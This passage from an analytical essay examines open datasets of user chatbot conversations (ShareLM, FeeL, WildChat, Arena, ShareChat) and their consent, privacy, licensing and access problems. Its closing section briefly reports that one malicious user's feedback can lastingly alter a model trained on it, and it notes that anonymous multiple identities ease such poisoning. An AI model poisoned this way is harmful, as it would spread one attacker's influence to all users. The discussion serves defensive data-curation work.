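People may also misjudge what helps them even when nobody is flattering them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people mathematics and trivia questions with step-by-step plans written by language models. Participants saw two plans and chose the one they expected to help more. They then worked through one of the two, picked at random, while the researchers recorded their speed and accuracy. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. Six reward models did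 about as badly, at 51% to 60%. Participants also did no better with the plan they had personally chosen. On average, only about seven people tried each plan, so chance must have mislabelled some plans as more helpful, which would push these percentages towards 50%. The true link between preference and usefulness may be somewhat stronger, but there is little sign that it is close.

Choshen (2025) seems to have had this study in mind when he wrote in a September post that "humans are bad at predicting what is helpful" and that reward models are too. This is a problem for much of the preference data he wants to open up, since a vote between two answers is usually such a prediction. Feedback within a conversation has a potential advantage because it can come after the user has tried the advice. A user who boils the vinegar can return to report that the limescale is still there, which someone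 voting before trying it would not know. However, many remarks come straight after reading, and the five categories do not separate verdicts based on experience from first impressions.

### FeeL's attempt at a continuous loop

The open experiments described so far mostly trained models on fixed sets of old conversations. Choshen and collaborators also wanted open models to keep learning from their users, especially in languages other than English. Their platform FeeL, short for "Feedback Loop", opened in March 2025 as a chat page on Hugging Face, with support from MIT, IBM, Cohere and others. Visitors chose a language and talked to an open model. They could rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask for another attempt, or rewrite it themselves.

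A rewrite is the most valuable of these because it provides both a rejected answer and a better one. It is especially useful when a model's Hebrew or Hindi is understandable but unnatural, a problem that a thumbs-down can't identify. Conversations that visitors chose to submit went into an open dataset. The launch announcement promised that feedback would also go straight into RLHF and improve the model "in real time".

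There is no public sign that this happened. The one model on the FeeL project's page dates from December 2024, three months before the launch. The dataset last changed in July 2025, and in May 2026 the chat page showed only an error. The dataset has about 1,220 rows, which have to cover many languages, while Kleine Buening and colleagues needed about 50,000 exchanges for their modest gains. With so little data, FeeL's developers could hardly have found out whether a continuous loop works.

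## Have people contributed, and what are the risks?

The ShareLM collection has nearly doubled since the 2024 paper, but very few people use the plugin. In November 2025, Choshen announced that over 4.5 million open chats were available in the ShareLM format. Four months later, Chromeboard listed 44 users for the plugin. By 6 June 2026, the tracking site ExtScope counted 35, three fewer than a month earlier.

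### Where the growth came from

Almost all of the growth seems to come from one release of WildChat. Choshen credited Yuntian Deng, one of WildChat's researchers, with 2 million new chats. The original WildChat had about a million conversations, and *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,199,860 in a newer version. Adding the extra 2.2 million to the 2.3 million in the ShareLM paper gives Choshen's total of 4.5 million. If the total was reached this way, WildChat makes up about 70% of the collection.

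The plugin can have contributed only a small share of the conversations in the collection. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give no separate count for it in their paper or on the project's web page. But even if 44 people had each held ten conversations a day for a year, they would have produced about 160,000, less than 4% of the collection.

Support for ChatGPT has not brought ShareLM the tenfold growth that Choshen had hoped for. The number of users has at most doubled, from 20 on a copy of the store page that lists August 2024 as the last update. Its few users seem to like it, with an average rating of 5.0 from eight reviews, though at least one is Choshen's own.

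Choshen calls himself a "Proud shareLM Donor" on his social media profile, but there are evidently few others. The plugin probably has so few users because, unlike ShareGPT or the free chat sites, it gives them nothing they want for themselves. ExtScope's *ShareGPT* page still listed about 30,000 users in July 2026, although the developers had abandoned that extension. Free access to a model does not guarantee success, though, as FeeL's small dataset shows.

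### What people agree to

WildChat's operators asked for permission before the conversation started, which *WildChat* (2024) describes as an "affirmative, consensual opt-in". They required no account, according to Ai2, the research institute that hosts the dataset's website. This consent is arguably clearer than consent to the ShareLM plugin, which users give once. The plugin then keeps recording on sites they visit for other reasons, though they have a day to change their minds.

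Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, accept a similar exchange. When the company was called LMArena, it told them that it might publish their prompts and votes.

Yan and colleagues collected the 142,808 conversations in their dataset, ShareChat, without asking the users. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Perplexity all let users create a public link to a conversation. The researchers searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for these links and downloaded the chats behind them. They point out that users had created the links voluntarily, that the team accessed no private accounts, and that an ethics board approved the work. Still, a person who sends a friend a link to a chat has agreed to let the friend read it, and perhaps strangers too, but has hardly agreed to appear in a training dataset.

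This route nevertheless provides the most recent data. According to its Hugging Face page, *sharetrawl* extends ShareChat by also finding links on GitHub, Reddit, Bluesky and other sites. It had 244,484 conversations from nine services in September 2026, and its maintainers update it every week. They started it partly because public chat datasets lag behind current use by six to twelve months. About 105,000 of its conversations date from 2026, whereas WildChat's latest release stops at July 2025.

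| Route | What people agree to | Public conversations | Latest data | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareLM plugin | Publication of their chats, with a day to delete them | No separate count | Continuous in principle | A few dozen volunteers |
| WildChat | Collection in return for free use of GPT models | About 3.2 million | July 2025 | Mostly developers and others in IT |
| Arena | Use for research and possible publication, in return for free use of many models | 140,000 with votes in the 2025 release | July 2025 | Many developers |
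| ShareChat | Making a single chat visible through a link | 142,808 | October 2025 | People who show their chats to others |
| sharetrawl | Making a single chat visible through a link | 244,484 | September 2026 | People who show their chats to others |

How a dataset is collected also affects its contents. ShareChat's conversations average 4.62 turns, compared with 1.61 in WildChat. Longer chats have more room for the complaints and corrections that Choshen's group wants to extract. But sharetrawl's maintainers acknowledge that shared chats are not representative of ordinary use.

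An automatic filter flagged 6.05% of user messages as toxic in WildChat, whose users knew about the collection, and 2.9% in ShareChat. These figures seem to contradict Yan and colleagues' suspicion that people behave better when they know researchers are watching. Ai2 suggests that anonymity encouraged WildChat's visitors to have conversations they would avoid on a site with accounts, while people who share a chat publicly probably leave out the embarrassing ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as model versions, so the gap does not measure the effect of consent alone.

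### Who gets Arena's data

Arena collects far more data than any of the open projects. In June 2026, Arena (2026) reported over 700 million conversations, 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users. There would be little need for a plugin if the public could download all of this, but the open release by LMArena (2025) contains only 140,000 conversations with one vote each, under 0.2% of the site's total votes. Arena is also now a business with an annualised run rate of $100 million, and it sells evaluations based on its users' feedback.

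A company that serves its own model on Arena sees much more data than the public does, because it receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. If someone else hosts the model, as is common with open models, its developer often has to rely on public data or request a 20% share of the conversations involving it.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of 2 million comparisons between models, most from January 2024 to April 2025, to estimate who had benefited from Arena's data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data, Google 19.2%, 83 open-weight models a combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models a combined 8.9%. Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while models from Reka, a smaller company, peaked at 3.3%. Companies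 could also test several unreleased versions at once, each of which brought in more prompts. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4.

Arena disputes this account, though the two sides nearly agree on the total share of open models. Arena puts it at 40.9% and says the researchers undercounted by leaving out models with open weights, but the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%. They disagree more about whether the distribution is fair. Arena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them, and that any developer may submit as many models as the site has room for. Both points are reasonable for a website that wants to keep its visitors, but they do not help an open developer whose model is rarely shown and runs on someone else's servers.

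Singh and colleagues tested whether access to Arena data matters by training three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data but with different shares of Arena conversations. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no Arena data, 42.7% when Arena conversations made up 30% of its training data, and 49.9% when they made up 70%. Its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not make it more knowledgeable.

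Arena objects that the test used a fixed set of prompts and a model as judge, so it does not show that a model would gain as much on the actual leaderboard. This is a fair criticism of a claim about rankings, but it matters less for Choshen's argument, because the experiment still suggests that conversations from a site's visitors help a model answer those visitors. It is uncertain whether they would help as much with other people's questions. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though Deng did not.

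*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposes that Arena release all its data, which would make the leaderboard fairer. It would also give open developers more conversations than ShareLM is ever likely to collect. But Arena sells services based on the data, so it has a strong reason to keep most of it private, and the decision is Arena's. Arena is therefore a useful source for open developers, as NVIDIA's models show, but they can't count on it. A full release would also make hundreds of millions of conversations public, too many to check by hand.

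### What anonymisation misses

Suppose a tenant pastes a landlord's letter into a chat and asks for help with a reply. Software can remove the landlord's name and phone number fairly reliably. But it will probably miss a detail such as the landlord being the dentist who owns the two blue houses by the station, which is enough for any neighbour to identify them. The tenant may have agreed to publish the chat, but the landlord has not and will probably never hear of it.

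ShareChat provides some evidence on how well software removes personal details. After software had deleted names, numbers and similar details, Yan and colleagues used another model to look for any that remained. It flagged about 63,500 of 1.3 million messages, or 4.9%. The researchers then checked a sample of 50 flagged entries and found that only 3.7% of the flags were correct. This low rate is a good result, but if it holds for all flagged messages, about 2,300 still contained personal details before the final round of filtering. The researchers checked only flagged messages, so they could not tell how many details both programs missed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report no comparable test of ShareLM's script.

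Better privacy protection can also make a dataset less diverse. The software that Yan and colleagues used to find names supports 11 languages, so they dropped conversations that were mostly in other languages. Language support also limited *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, which left out WildChat's non-English conversations because its tools relied on English training data.

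Details outside the text can also identify people. According to *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*, the complete version of WildChat includes the technical information that a browser sends with each request. This version has 4.7 million conversations, including toxic ones, and its owners reject applications for access that give only a vague reason such as "for research purposes". The ShareLM plugin collects less information than WildChat does.

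Most of ShareLM's safeguards, such as the pause button and the one-day delay, depend on the user noticing a problem. Other people can use the project's contact form to report a chat that violates their privacy, but they first have to find out that the chat exists.

Once a chat is published, nobody can reliably take it back. The scraped ShareGPT conversations, for example, are still on Hugging Face. Sharetrawl has stricter rules than most. Its maintainers approve each applicant by hand, remove chats on request at the next weekly update, and erase older versions so the chats don't remain there. Users must promise to delete any chat the maintainers report as withdrawn. ShareLM could adopt similar rules for the plugin's data, but it would then have to control who downloads the data, which conflicts with the aim of making it as open as possible.

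### Whose conversations are missing?

WildChat and Arena both attract people who work with computers. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none mentioning Chaucer. A model trained on these chats will learn much more about what programmers want than about what retired teachers or nurses want.

The large sites have become more diverse, at least in language. About 24% of Arena's prompts were in languages other than English in April 2023, and 43.5% were by January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. ShareChat is 61.8% English and 18% Japanese. People came to these sites for the models, so the sites did not need a campaign for each language. ShareLM's designers wanted to reach beyond narrow English-speaking communities, but the store page lists the extension in English only, and a few dozen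 volunteers cannot represent a much wider population.

### Terms that limit reuse

Some published chat datasets restrict how people can use them. ShareChat's licence permits only non-commercial research, and users must also follow the terms of the service that each conversation came from. Sharetrawl inherits these conditions and also forbids redistribution. ShareLM therefore could not copy these newer chats into its own collection without permission. A university group could study them, but a company such as NVIDIA would have to leave them out of a commercial model's training data.

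The ShareLM plugin avoids one of these obstacles because its users can give permission for their own messages. But providers' conditions on the answers still apply, and are probably stricter now that the plugin also records closed models. Releasing only the users' messages might avoid part of the problem, and developers could then have an open model write new answers, as Jin and colleagues did with WildChat.

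### Malicious feedback

Some contributors may want to do harm. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which Choshen co-wrote, found that one ordinary user's feedback can lastingly change how a model trained on it behaves for everyone.

Malicious feedback is a problem for any developer that trains on users' ratings, including the large companies. Outsiders can look for suspicious entries in an open dataset, but an attacker can also see which entries were accepted. The plugin has no accounts, so one person can easily join under several identities, and it has so few users that a persistent person could supply a large part of its data. While the plugin is this small, the group can read new chats before releasing them. If it attracted as many people as Choshen hopes, the group would need another way to catch malicious feedback, especially since the plugin's designers plan to automate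 the release.
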